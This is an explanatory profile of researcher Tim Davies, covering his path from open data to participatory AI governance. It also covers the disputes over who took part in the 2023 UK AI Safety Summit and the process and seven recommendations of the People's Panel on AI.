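# Tim Davies on participatory AI governance and the 2023 People's Panel on AI

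## Tim Davies's work from open data to AI governance

Tim Davies is a researcher and facilitator who works on how members of the public can take part in decisions about data and artificial intelligence (AI). He is Research and Practice Director of Connected by Data, a UK group that campaigns for communities to have a say in governing both. His work matters to AI policy chiefly because of the People's Panel on AI, in which a small group of the public, chosen by lottery, followed the UK government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. His Tech Policy Press contributor biography, *Tim Davies*, credits him with leading the panel's development. By then he had spent more than a decade examining whether citizens gain any power when governments publish data.

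A few terms recur in his proposals on AI. In public deliberation, members of the public learn about an issue, hear different views, discuss them with a facilitator and reach considered conclusions. Respondents to an opinion poll, by contrast, can answer without having learned about the issue. Sortition means choosing participants by lottery, usually adjusted so that the group resembles the population on traits such as age and gender. A mini-public is a small group chosen by sortition to deliberate on behalf of a wider public, or as a sample of it. A citizens' assembly is a larger and longer mini-public, often of around 100 people and usually commissioned by a public body.

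Suppose a city council holds a citizens' assembly to advise on whether its housing office should use software to rank applicants. It writes to 10,000 randomly chosen addresses, and 400 people volunteer. The organisers draw 100 names from the volunteers so that the mix of ages, genders and districts matches the city's. Over several weekends, these 100 people question housing officers, tenants and the software's makers, debate the issue in small groups and vote on recommendations. A smaller version, with twelve people meeting for two days, would still be a mini-public, a broader term that includes citizens' assemblies.

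### Youth work and the data.gov.uk study

Davies came to data through youth work. Between 2003 and 2006 he was a part-time trainer and consultant with the National Youth Agency, and in 2005 he set up Practical Participation, a company that used technology to support young people's participation, according to *Interview with Tim Davies* (2010) on the UK government's data blog. He finished a degree in politics, philosophy and economics at Oxford in 2006. In a 2008 study guide for the Open University, he and his co-writers asked youth workers to write down every decision from a recent session and then work out which ones had mattered. Davies returned to this exercise in *(Mid-)weeknotes* (2022), while thinking about who should decide what happens to data. He wrote that empowerment does not come from "simply sharing every decision", and that somebody has to work out which decisions need sharing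 and through what process.

In 2009 he began a master's degree in the Social Science of the Internet at the Oxford Internet Institute. He told the institute in *Alumni Story* (2019) that he had been relying on academic research in his work and wanted to be able to read it properly. He planned to write his dissertation about young people on social networking sites, but on the day his proposal was due, the government launched a test version of data.gov.uk and invited him to a briefing for bloggers, and he rewrote the proposal on the train.

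The new website was a portal for open data. In *How might open data contribute to good governance* (2012), an article for the Commonwealth Governance Handbook, Davies described open data as accessible, machine-readable and openly licensed. This means that anyone can download it, process it with standard software and pass it on. His example was a national budget published only as a printed report, with hundreds of tables in different layouts. Anyone who wants to compare the budget with actual spending must first retype the tables, which could take weeks, and may then find that copyright forbids wider use of the result. The government can remove both obstacles by publishing the original spreadsheets under an open licence.

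Researchers had already studied the economic value of such data and how governments got it online. Davies wanted to know what people did with it. He took part in open data events, interviewed users and ran an online survey, and his analysis eventually covered more than 40 cases of use. He recruited survey respondents through open calls, with a prize draw for shopping vouchers, so enthusiasts probably make up much of the sample. He himself appealed for more replies from people who did not think of themselves as "data-geeks". Such a sample can help identify what kinds of use exist, but not how common each is.

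He summarised the results in September 2010 in a message announcing *Open data, democracy and public sector reform* (2010), the report based on the dissertation. Some users were residents who looked up facts in a spreadsheet, without an app, and used them in a local campaign. Journalists, companies and independent citizens could now offer their own interpretations of official figures, but the government kept some of its power as gatekeeper because it still set the categories in which it recorded and released the data. Businesses and social entrepreneurs had used the data to improve public services, but Davies found no case in which it had helped a local community debate how its services worked and then change them.

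That missing case is the most relevant to his later work, and he discussed its political side a few months afterwards. Writing to an open-government mailing list in December 2010, in a thread titled *UK Government transparency update (and democracy?)*, he distinguished three ways open data might serve democracy. People can use it to hold politicians to account and campaign for change, to work with officials on policies and services, or, as individual consumers, to choose a better school or hospital. He thought entrepreneurs' uses had more in common with the second and third than with democracy as collective decision-making. He then listed questions for the movement, including who gains and who loses power when a government releases data, and who decides which data it releases.

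### Who gains when governments publish data

Davies took these questions abroad with the World Wide Web Foundation, a non-profit founded by the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee. He was research coordinator for its open data programme from 2013 to 2015, according to the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, where he was a fellow. The main project was a study of open data in developing countries, with funding from Canada's International Development Research Centre. *Researching the emerging impacts of open data* (Davies and Perini, 2016) reports that an open call in 2012 brought in more than 90 proposals, from which the organisers chose 17 case studies on three continents. Researchers from developing countries led the teams. One team studied who used Nigeria's online budget, and another studied whether Kenya's open data portal had helped people in slums and remote settlements.

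Earlier research had mostly begun with the supply of data and then asked about demand. Davies and his colleagues told the teams to begin with a decision, such as how to divide a city budget, and work back to the data involved. They also split the usual claim that publishing data makes governments accountable into two steps. Publication leads to transparency only if someone outside government can obtain and understand the data, and transparency leads to accountability only if someone can demand an explanation and impose a penalty. Either step can fail, most likely for people with the least schooling, equipment and connections. Davies and Perini called this risk a "data divide", a term they took from the community informatics scholar Michael Gurstein, who had warned that open data might empower only the already empowered.

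An earlier working paper, *Researching the emerging impacts of open data* by Davies, Perini and Alonso (2013), cites a case in which officials digitised land records and property developers used them to take land from the poor. In Nepal, researchers on the project encountered the concern that neighbouring countries with bigger technology industries would take the profits from Nepali data. These are individual cases and concerns, and nobody measured how the gains were divided between rich and poor. Davies and Perini acknowledged this limit when they changed a label in their framework from "emerging impacts" to "emerging outcomes", on the ground that case studies cannot give robust proof of impact.

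Davies led the development of the Open Data Barometer, a survey comparing open data policies between countries. He presented it in a talk at Harvard, which Stempeck and Graeff liveblogged in *Unpacking open data*. By their account, he showed a chart of what governments had opened across 77 countries. Governments were most willing to publish census and trade figures, for which there was little demand. Maps and transport data, which many people wanted, were less often open. Company and land records, the most useful for holding the powerful to account, were the least open. Very few of the datasets he had analysed met the full definition of open data. Stempeck and Graeff also noted that he started from the conviction that people affected by a decision should have a role in shaping it. He closed by recommending that the open data movement drop its slogan "raw data now" and consider who takes part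 in designing public information systems.

Davies was a doctoral student at the University of Southampton during these years, researching the same subject. His current biography, Connected by Data's *Tim Davies*, lists his Oxford degrees but no doctorate. In 2015 he helped set up Open Data Services Co-operative, a worker-owned company, and was a director until 2018. It does technical work for transparency projects, including work on a common format for publishing government contracts.

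### Open data meets AI

In 2019 Davies co-edited *The State of Open Data*, a survey of the movement's first decade, and wrote its chapter on AI. In that chapter, *Algorithms and AI* (Davies, 2019), he set out three connections between the two fields. First, developers can use open data for machine learning, in which a program improves by processing examples. Second, algorithms can search open data for patterns that no person would have time to find. A crowdfunded project in Brazil had used such a system to check more than 1.5 million expense claims by politicians, and had flagged over 8,000 suspicious payments for people to investigate. Third, the supply of open data affects who can build AI.

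In the chapter, Davies was most sceptical about this last point. Several open data pioneers came out of AI research, and the people who shaped data.gov.uk had hoped that software would one day reason over a web of well-structured public records. But in the boom that followed the image-recognition advances of 2012, many of the biggest applications ran on personal data that companies had gathered from their own users. Davies quoted Jeni Tennison, then at the Open Data Institute, who thought openness still did good overall but that "more data disproportionately benefits big tech", because large firms can combine public data with their own private data and have the computing power to exploit both. He concluded that unequal access to AI undermined the hope that opening data would "inevitably level the playing field". The remedies in the chapter's opening summary are still about data policy: release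 data strategically to expose bias, build more inclusive data infrastructure, and use open data to support "collective responses" to social problems. His next piece on the subject was "Inclusive AI needs inclusive data standards", an essay for the Rockefeller Foundation's *AI+1* (2020).

He was also founding director of the Global Data Barometer, a worldwide comparison of how countries govern, publish and use data for the public good. (Tech Policy Press calls him a co-founder.) He handed the project to Silvana Fumega in mid-2021 and returned that December to help finish the report, according to *Weeknotes* (2022), the working diary he keeps on Connected by Data's website. The report came out in May 2022, in his second week in his new job. In his next *Weeknotes* (2022), he wrote that, "with hindsight", the Barometer might have done more justice to different ideas of the public good if its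 measures had given participation greater prominence. But every measure had to rest on a globally agreed norm, and he was unsure which existing norms could support a measure of public participation in governing data.

### Connected by Data

Tennison, previously chief executive of the Open Data Institute, founded Connected by Data and is its executive director. In *About me*, she describes it as a campaign to put community "at the centre of data narratives, practices and policies". Davies joined as Research Director at the start of May 2022 and is now Research and Practice Director.

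The usual way of protecting people is to tell each person how a company will use their data and ask them to agree. The group's case begins with the objection that this kind of consent covers only one person at a time. A tenant can refuse to share her records with a landlord's software, but her refusal does not determine whether the software should score everyone else on her street, or whether those scores will affect her rent. In *Weeknotes* for June 2022, Davies complained that a large conference on personal data was "doubling-down" on individual control, and that people at another event had found it hard even to imagine controlling data collectively. Looking back in *Weeknotes* (2026), he named the "necessity, and inadequacy, of individual data rights" as a core challenge that gave rise to Connected by Data, and called collective governance a complement to consent.

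While commenting in 2022 on plans for a public dialogue about health data, Davies distinguished between two kinds of collective decision, those a group makes and those made for the group's benefit. A group can decide by a show of hands, with people voting purely out of self-interest and the majority winning. Deciding for collective benefit requires something closer to public deliberation, which gets people thinking about how they depend on one another.

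In his first weeks in the job, Davies also considered how to write law for technology that keeps changing. Proposed British and European data laws of 2022 relied on lists, for instance of the purposes for which a company could use data without first weighing its own interests against people's rights. A list fixed by Parliament goes out of date, but if ministers can add to it later, lobbyists can press for additions and there may be little scrutiny. Davies suggested replacing the list with a participatory process, or at least requiring one before anybody changed the list. He said he did not yet know whether there was a precedent.

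Much of Davies's early work was a search for broader precedents. He began a database of cases in which organisations had involved the public in governing data, coding about one a day. After two weeks he noticed that most of the cases had produced "quite general recommendations" and few had directly shaped a particular decision. This was a first impression from a handful of examples, but critics make the same complaint about mini-publics in general.

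The group came to AI through data regulation. At the end of November 2022, a year before the summit, the group held the first of a series of online discussions, on "Data and AI regulation around the world", which Davies mentions in Connected by Data's *Weeknotes* (2022). By March 2026 AI took up most of his working week, and he was planning the first meeting of a project to bring public deliberation into United Nations talks on AI. That month he also became co-convenor of the Green Party of England and Wales's policy group on science and technology, so he now argues for public participation from inside a political party as well as from a campaign.

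Davies says that his youth work informs how he thinks about sharing decisions over data, and that working at Connected by Data changed his view of the Barometer. In the 2019 chapter he reasons from the limits of open data to the unequal power that AI brings. He does not say in any of these writings that his open-data findings led him to set up a citizens' panel on AI. That is an interpretation, though it fits the record well enough, because he had been looking since 2010 for communities that debated public decisions together and had found few. He also distinguishes data governance from AI. After a London workshop on researchers' access to platform data in March 2026, he wrote that it had been "refreshing" to get back to data governance, "rather than AI".

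## The dispute over who was heard at the 2023 AI Safety Summit

The UK government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit was about frontier AI, the government's term for the most capable general-purpose models. In its introductory guide, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government chose to focus on two risks. One was misuse, such as a criminal using a model to help plan a cyber or biological attack. The other was loss of control, meaning that an advanced system no longer acts in line with human intentions.

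The UK government planned for around 100 participants, but about 150 representatives came over the two days, according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Campaigners spent October guessing who would attend, and Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* mentioned a delayed freedom of information request. The guest list, published in the government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) series, has 27 governments besides the UK's, seven international organisations, 40 companies and industry bodies, and 46 academic and civil society organisations. At least 17 of those 46 are universities or parts of universities. Half of the 40 companies and industry bodies are headquartered in the United States, as UKTN reported in *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The list includes the Chinese government, Alibaba and Tencent, but no trade unions.

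On the first day, the guests met in closed roundtables and the chairs reported back on a livestream. On the second, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak brought together a smaller group. The main diplomatic result was the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to work together on understanding and managing AI's risks. The UK government put most weight on scientific cooperation. The signatories also affirmed "the necessity and urgency" of addressing bias, privacy and human rights, but Hawes and Hall (2023) note in *After the Summit* that the signatories' resolutions did not cover these concerns. Some governments and the leading developers also agreed that governments would test new models before release.

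### Official consultation and the AI Fringe

Before the summit, the government's technology department held official events with four partners: the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the Royal Society and techUK, a trade association. The British Academy describes its event as a private roundtable. More events followed. The government counted 24 in its summary of the engagement, which is a third guide in its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) series. Members of the public could put questions on X to Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, and on LinkedIn to Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary. The government also published an international survey of public opinion on AI safety.

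People without an invitation to the summit could go to the AI Fringe, a programme of events held in London and elsewhere from 30 October to 3 November, with its main stage at the British Library. According to AIhub's *AI Fringe* (2023), its organisers ran it "completely independently" of the summit and hoped to reach communities that debates about AI usually leave out. It was not a protest event, and the partners listed in *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, a collection that Connected by Data helped edit, include Google DeepMind and Accenture as well as Mozilla and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

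Donelan's opening speech, *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, called such events "absolutely crucial" for ensuring that "the voices of broader society are heard loud and clear". But the Fringe had no formal part in the summit, and no one at Bletchley had to consider what its audiences said. Clifford and Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, joined a Fringe discussion on 3 November, after the summit had ended. The next edition of Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) listed the discussion.

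### The case for a small summit on frontier AI

Clifford announced the limit of about 100 people in early October, citing the small venue and the aim of a tightly focused meeting (UKTN, *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*, 2023). Some worried that big firms would use the summit to shut out competitors. Clifford replied, in posts quoted by Tech Monitor, that companies building potentially dangerous systems should face greater scrutiny, while those with a narrower focus should be free to innovate. He repeated this after the summit in *What does the future of AI look like?*, adding that only a few companies had the resources to build frontier models. On this reasoning, the big developers were at Bletchley because they were the companies that needed more scrutiny.

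The government accepted that bias, misinformation and mass automation mattered too. It argued that existing bodies such as the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 were better placed to deal with them, and that its own plans for AI regulation covered them domestically. The Council of Europe was already negotiating a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy. Hawes and Hall thought no other forum was about to produce international cooperation on long-term risks, and saw no clear sign that the summit had held back work on nearer-term ones.

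Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, wrote the fullest defence of the summit in *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, published by the Blavatnik School of Government. He argued that nobody held a comparable conversation when the internet was young, and that cyber attacks and other online harms have resulted. He thought Sunak was right to invite China's government, because global rules on AI would mean little without its signature. He also thought critics were comparing Bletchley with an event that nobody had offered to hold, and wrote that "the alternative was not a better summit." According to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*, Clifford said it was "remarkable" that the organisers had achieved so much in ten weeks.

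Another argument is that ministers already represent the public. The chair's notes from a roundtable on national policy, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), refer to "the unique role of governments to act on behalf of their citizens". This argument is weaker for the governments at Bletchley that were not elected.

These defenders conceded some points about attendance. Martin wrote that the conversation needed to include far more than a hundred or so people, and he shared the worry that hype about existential threats could divert effort from current ones. Hawes and Hall answered critics of the agenda but found it "more difficult to disagree" with complaints that human rights and safety organisations were absent.

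### Davies's criticism

Davies spent the week with the People's Panel on AI, whose members were attending Fringe sessions, and wrote bulletins about it. In *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2*, written after the panel's first afternoon, he discussed the government's engagement summary and objected that the official events had involved "few (if any) direct discussions with members of the public" about why they might distrust AI. Yet the government was reporting "public scepticism and fears" as an obstacle to adoption, and seemed to suggest that communication campaigns about AI's benefits might be the answer.

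The government's account supports what he wrote about discussions. The government presented the events as part of a "truly inclusive public dialogue", but the participants it describes came mainly from business, charities, research and the media. It also says ministers met community groups, so "few (if any)" is safer than "none". The online sessions were open to anyone, but neither they nor the opinion survey amounted to public deliberation.

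His reading of the passage on trust is less well supported. The line about scepticism and fears comes from a list of participants' suggestions, including one that the government should communicate more about AI's benefits. The government had warned that the views in the summary were not its policy or a consensus, and that some might come from a single participant. Davies left out that other participants had called for citizen engagement and stressed "the importance of hearing public views".

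Better evidence for his suspicion appeared after he wrote. In the chair's summary of 2 November, the government reported agreement that governments should lead in building public trust, "which requires clarity about the technology itself". Industry contributors to the Fringe's collected perspectives also wanted the government to educate the public and showcase successful uses. Both passages present trust largely as a result of people understanding AI.

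After his afternoon with the panel, Davies wrote instead that as people learn about technologies, they might come to trust some more and others less. If so, the government could not count on information alone to raise trust, and would need what he called "an open conversation". He based this early impression on about a dozen people and had not compared the two approaches. He also thought that talking about familiar products could help with rules for frontier models. Panel members had questioned the default settings for smart-speaker recordings and what social media algorithms should aim for, and he believed such examples helped people work out which values future rules should protect.

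The small venue explains why there was no citizens' assembly at Bletchley, but the government and its partners held two dozen events elsewhere and could have given one of them to members of the public. Shortage of time is a better answer to the criticism. Connected by Data replied to it in its *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023), an unsigned account of the week's third day of panel meetings. The project had come together in six weeks, and after about six hours of discussion the members could offer "informed views and opinions". Six weeks is less than the government had for the summit, although assembling a dozen people from England is far easier than assembling 28 governments. The judgement that the members' views were informed also comes from the organisation that ran the panel.

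### The open letter

On Monday 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak calling the summit "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, and Open Rights Group, which campaigns on online privacy and free expression. Amnesty International, Liberty and Mozilla signed, as did American, European and international union federations, the largest of which represents 191 million workers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* also lists members of the House of Lords among the signatories.

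The signatories wrote that the summit had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI, and that civil society's involvement had been "selective and limited". They objected to a closed event about the remote risks of systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Their own examples of harm were workers fired by algorithm, lenders profiling applicants by postcode, and police using discredited software to predict crime. They wanted the communities most exposed to these harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table".

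Cantwell-Corn spoke for Connected by Data, where he was senior campaigns and policy officer, in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. Davies also worked there, but neither Connected by Data's announcement of the letter nor Open Rights Group's credits him with a part in it, so its claims are those of the signatories. At least one signatory, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also had a place at the summit.

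### Citizens, organised groups and the agenda

Ministers and company executives had many of the seats at Bletchley, and some of the civil society guests were outspoken critics of the industry, so "expert-only" would be a poor description of the summit. One guest, the Collective Intelligence Project, had just worked with the AI company Anthropic to draw up principles for a model from the opinions of around 1,000 Americans. The summit's critics made three different complaints, each with its own remedy.

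In his bulletin, Davies criticised the consultation before the summit because ordinary citizens had no part in it. Nobody attended the summit itself simply as a member of the public either, since the guest list consists of governments and organisations. Public deliberation, for example through a mini-public, would be a remedy.

The letter's signatories wanted more room for unions and civil society groups, and some of the people who attended the summit agreed. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), twelve organisations and individuals from the summit described their views as those of "a limited few" and asked for a wider range of voices, particularly from outside the Global North. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), Kak told the leaders and executives present that she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the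 room". More seats for such groups would not have satisfied Davies. A union official speaks for members and usually arrives with a position, whereas people chosen by sortition represent no organisation.

Many of the same critics thought the agenda too narrow. In their communique, the attendees called for enforcing existing laws as a first step, arguing that a decade of evidence already showed harm from AI. Connected by Data shared the complaint and ran a workshop on 31 October to design an alternative summit. Freeguard reports in *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?* that participants chose none of the 12 topics offered from a parliamentary committee's list and voted instead for five additions. The organisers had proposed two of these, democracy and "people power", and participants had suggested the others, including equity. Davies argued in his bulletin that the public's experience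 of everyday AI was relevant to AI governance, but he did not ask for the summit to drop frontier AI.

### What people inside the summit said about the public

Some senior participants wanted the public more involved. Computer Weekly reported that Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, told reporters future summits should include more trade unions, workers and "ordinary people". McLean, who had chaired the roundtable on science, said on the livestream that decision-makers needed to "actually hear" the public as well as consult it. "It's us that need to learn how to hear," she added. Davies had written something similar the day before.

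Marietje Schaake, a technology policy specialist at Stanford University, chaired the roundtable on bringing frontier AI into society. Connected by Data reported that at the summit she had "highlighted calls" for randomly selected citizens to take part in AI advisory bodies. The official summary of her roundtable recommends that governments include "a wide cross section of citizens", for example on advisory boards, alongside technical experts and civil society. It does not mention random selection, so a government could follow the recommendation by appointing citizens directly. The two accounts are compatible, because Schaake may have said more than was included in the written summary. But the report of random selection comes from Connected by Data, which was campaigning for public participation, and even it described her as passing on other people's calls.

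The recommendation does not appear in the summaries of the second day's roundtables, which are also part of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) series. Participants in those roundtables favoured "bringing in academia and civil society", and discussed the wider public as people who needed new skills and better services.

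## The People's Panel on AI: how it worked and what it recommended

In the weeks before the summit, Davies listened to a podcast episode about Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review and citizens' juries, which are mini-publics that hear evidence and give a verdict. He then circulated a rough concept note proposing that members of the public review the summit and the AI Fringe. His reason, given in a post on Connected by Data's *Behind the scenes* page, was that everyone would feel the effects of AI, so the debate needed more than "industry, government or elite institutional voices".

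Voters in Oregon can pass or reject laws directly, often without much information about the measures on the ballot. For the Citizens' Initiative Review, organisers choose about two dozen voters by lottery to study one measure for four or five days. The group then writes a one-page statement for the pamphlet that the state mails to every registered voter. The first group met for five days in August 2010 to consider longer minimum prison sentences, according to *Evaluation of the 2010 Citizens' Initiative Review* (2021). A year later, the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 365 Oregon Laws 2011* (2011) set up a commission for the reviews. Most voters learn of the statements, according to *The Citizens' Initiative Review*, a summary on the legislature's website, but this finding rests on telephone surveys with response rates of 9% in 2010 and 4% in 2012.

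An Oregon panel considers a yes-or-no question, which its readers then decide by voting. Davies adapted the model to a week of talks with no vote at the end. His panel, like the Fringe, had no formal part in the summit. He and his colleagues call the format a deliberative review, in which a mini-public follows an event or policy process as it happens and publishes its own assessment.

### Recruitment and funding

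Connected by Data had about six weeks to set up the panel. The Mozilla Foundation was the main funder. Two Cambridge bodies, the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science and the Public and the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery, also contributed, and the Ada Lovelace Institute paid for an independent evaluation. Hopkins Van Mil, which specialises in public deliberation, ran the discussions. The firm's *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023) promised a public report with recommendations to government, industry, civil society and academia. The project's advisory group included a director of Milltown Partners, the consultancy that ran the Fringe, so the panel was partly reviewing the work of one of the project's advisers.

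The Sortition Foundation, which runs lotteries of this kind, recruited the panel. Davies reported in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* that it sent details to people on an opt-in list and more than 490 expressed an interest. It drew 12 of them, aged 22 to 70, half of them women, with an ethnic mix close to the UK's. It also balanced the group by region, rural or urban location and the level of deprivation where they lived, according to Tennison and Davies in *Let's give people power over AI*, an essay for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation. Some members were confident explaining how AI works, while others were completely new to it.

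Davies named only 11 members when he thanked them at the end of the week, and did not explain in his bulletins why there was one fewer. They all came from England, although several of their recommendations were for the whole country. (The Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science and the Public describes them as coming from across the UK.)

*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a paper on using mini-publics to govern data, describes the smallest common type, the citizens' council, as about 15 people meeting for one or two days. By that standard, the People's Panel was small but fairly long. The opt-in list is a bigger weakness. The paper makes clear that volunteering before the lottery is normal, but an organiser who writes to random addresses reaches people who have never thought of joining a panel. Everyone on the People's Panel had volunteered twice, first for the list and then for the panel. The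 Sortition Foundation could correct for age or region, but not for the absence of people who never volunteer for such things.

Even so, the lottery reached people Connected by Data would not otherwise have met. Davies wrote in December 2023 that the group usually found participants through its existing networks, or one step beyond them, and that the lottery had broken it out of those "bubbles".

### Four days in London

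The members first met on Zoom for two hours on Wednesday 25 October. They were asked for one word about how they felt, and their answers ranged from "frightened" and "nervous" to "curious" and "potential". They were already thinking about jobs, social media and becoming dependent on AI, and many of their positive examples came from healthcare.

They travelled to London the following Tuesday. After discussing AI products they knew from daily life, they went to the British Library to hear speakers including Nick Clegg of Meta and the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt. Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation then helped them reflect on the afternoon. Davies recorded some of their early questions, such as whether anyone could teach an AI system common sense, and what would happen to the "sixth sense" that interviewers use to read a job applicant's body language.

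On Wednesday 1 November, as the summit opened, the members tried generative AI tools. In one session, ChatGPT named Boris Johnson as prime minister as of its last update in January 2022. At the time of the session, Rishi Sunak had been prime minister for just over a year. Davies wrote in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* that many members had not known that a model lacks information from after its training data ends. The members also visited the Hopes and Fears Lab, a Kavli Centre project where scientists talk with visitors one to one. One member came away thinking that medical AI's main benefit was "time saving".

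At a Fringe session on public voice that day, members asked whether the whole debate was "the wrong way around", because it started from technology rather than from what is good for society. They spent the evening discussing questions that started with people's lives, such as how they wanted to work and travel.

On Thursday, after a Fringe session on the future of work, the members watched recordings of the summit's livestream. They then questioned four experts on who should do what in AI governance. One was Katie Arthur, an official in the government's technology department, and the others came from a philanthropic organisation, a university research programme and an institute that studies work. That evening the members wrote a "postcard from the future", imagining a 2028 in which AI had gone well. In it, AI had helped with cancer research and food production, and people spent less time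 looking at screens.

They drafted recommendations on Friday morning and presented them at 13:30 at Friends House, near Euston station, to an audience in the room and online. By then they had seen much more of the Fringe than of the summit, which they knew mainly from the recordings and the Bletchley Declaration.

### The seven recommendations

Davies published the recommendations the same day in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*. Some of the reasoning behind them is in a chapter that Connected by Data edited from the panel's discussions for the AI Fringe's collected perspectives. The organisers acknowledge there that members did not agree on every point, but they published no votes or dissenting views with the list, so readers cannot tell which recommendations every member supported.

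The members wanted a UK system of governance "that places citizens at the heart of decision making". One member did not want to leave decisions about AI to the government or to AI experts, and said both "need to come to the middle, and the middle is us". The members proposed that roundtables of scientists, ethicists, companies and civil society groups supply evidence, and that the government and citizens then work with the roundtables on decisions. If the health service were considering software to rank patients for surgery, for example, surgeons and developers might explain how accurate it was, and a group of citizens would help officials decide whether to use it.

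The recommendation does not specify who would choose these citizens or what would happen if they disagreed with ministers. The organisers later described a milder role for citizens. The Fringe chapter calls for citizen representation "alongside" scientists, industry and others while the government forms policy. In a March 2024 write-up of an online discussion about the panel, Connected by Data expected deliberative reviews to give the public influence over policymakers, but not necessarily the power to make decisions.

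Two more recommendations would give the public a continuing role. The first is for a global governing body that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, including those of the Global South. The second is for a continued national conversation on AI that keeps the People's Panel going. In the second, the members compared themselves with jurors, whom the state already trusts with decisions that change people's lives. They also asked why the UK was not developing stronger binding law, as the European Union was. One said, "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?"

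Connected by Data campaigns for public involvement, and it chose what the members saw during the week, including the session on public voice. An outside firm led their discussions, and the members may well have come to want more public involvement because they had just experienced it. But a panel convened by an organisation with no stake in the question might have given public involvement less weight.

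Work was another early concern. The members asked for a "safe transition", with training to help people into jobs alongside AI, and suggested that employers pay into a "tax pot" for retraining. If an insurer replaced most of its claims handlers with software, for example, staff who lost their jobs could use the fund to train for other work, even if the insurer offered them nothing. The members did not set a rate or decide which employers would pay. Charging all employers would include firms that had never used AI, while charging only those that cut jobs because of AI would require someone to establish why each job had gone.

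Someone in the audience on Friday liked this recommendation because it was specific, "with training and taxes". Tennison and Davies left the fund out of the version in their essay.

The members also recommended raising awareness of AI's opportunities and its risks, such as social media addiction, in schools, homes, workplaces and communities. One member said children must learn "to discern what is real, what's not real", and wondered where the money for teachers would come from.

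To make AI more transparent, the members suggested a "black box flight recorder" for AI models that would protect companies' intellectual property but could be "shared openly when things go wrong". The idea comes from aviation, where a flight recorder stores data throughout every flight and investigators examine it after an accident. With a recorder for AI, a bank might have to log each version of its lending model, the information the model used about each applicant and the decision it reached. Competitors would not see the log, but a regulator could use it to work out what had happened if the bank seemed to be refusing women unfairly.

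The phrase "shared openly" suggests that anyone could read the record. The AI Fringe chapter describes the record as a tamper-proof audit trail for investigators and inquiries, which would give the public much less access. The comparison with aircraft is also weak because a plane crash is obvious, while a woman whose bank turns her down sees only her own refusal, so nobody may realise there is anything to investigate. One member separately called for "full disclosure" of things such as social media algorithms. That would make hidden faults easier to find, but would reduce the secrecy the recorder is meant to preserve.

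The remaining recommendation, the vaguest, is for "inclusive collaboration" on a vision of life in which AI is used "to enhance and balance human needs". It fits the members' complaint that the debate started from technology, and the organisers made it the panel's primary challenge to governments. One member took it to mean paying more attention to how technology could improve disabled people's lives.

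### Red lines and the verdict on the week

The panel also discussed red lines for AI. Members did not want it to increase inequality or division, profile people in ways that encourage discrimination, or abuse personal data. They also opposed using it to replace human contact where such contact was best for society, or to replace people in critical roles such as judge or juror, as Davies summarised in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*. Parliament could turn the rule about courts into law fairly easily, but a ban on increasing inequality would be much harder to apply because people disagree about what counts and a product's effects may take years to appear.

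On Friday morning the members also assessed how well the summit and Fringe had represented the public's concerns. They were glad to hear about jobs, education, elections and the creative industries, and welcomed the Bletchley Declaration's recognition that AI safety matters. They wanted to hear more about climate change, the power technologists hold, current harms (particularly through social media) and how citizens should be involved.

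Much of this overlaps with the open letter to Sunak, but the members also wanted to hear more about practical safety systems to deal with AI "as a possible weapon of mass destruction". They evidently took catastrophic risk seriously and were closer on that subject to the summit's agenda than to its critics.

### What the organisers concluded

In its March 2024 write-up, Connected by Data argued that the results "prove" the public can understand AI quickly and "for relatively little cost", though it gave no figure. Henrietta Hopkins, the lead facilitator, had worried that such a fast process would not do deliberation justice. Afterwards she said that she had kept strictly to the principles of deliberation and was trying to use "lightning deliberation" in other work. She was judging her own project, but she had slower ones to compare it with. The independent evaluator praised the team and members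 for their "flexibility and adaptability", but Connected by Data published that comment the day before the members drafted their recommendations.

The panel is good evidence that a dozen people can agree on a usable list of proposals in a week. It is less clear how much they had to learn to do so. In the AI Fringe chapter, the organisers describe members who had "little knowledge about AI" on Monday and by Friday could add points "that would otherwise be absent" from the debate. Yet the Sortition Foundation had deliberately included people who felt able to explain AI. Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of techUK, congratulated the members on Friday but told them that some of their points were already "very much part of the debate". He thought their crucial point was the need to involve people.

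Davies also came to think that learning what AI cannot do makes people more hopeful about it. In his bulletin on Wednesday's sessions, he quoted a facilitator who had noticed this, and he and Tennison developed the idea in their essay. They wrote that the members' main emotion at the start was fear, but that once members saw that ChatGPT could not answer a question about the day's weather, AI became "less magical, and more of a tool they could wield".

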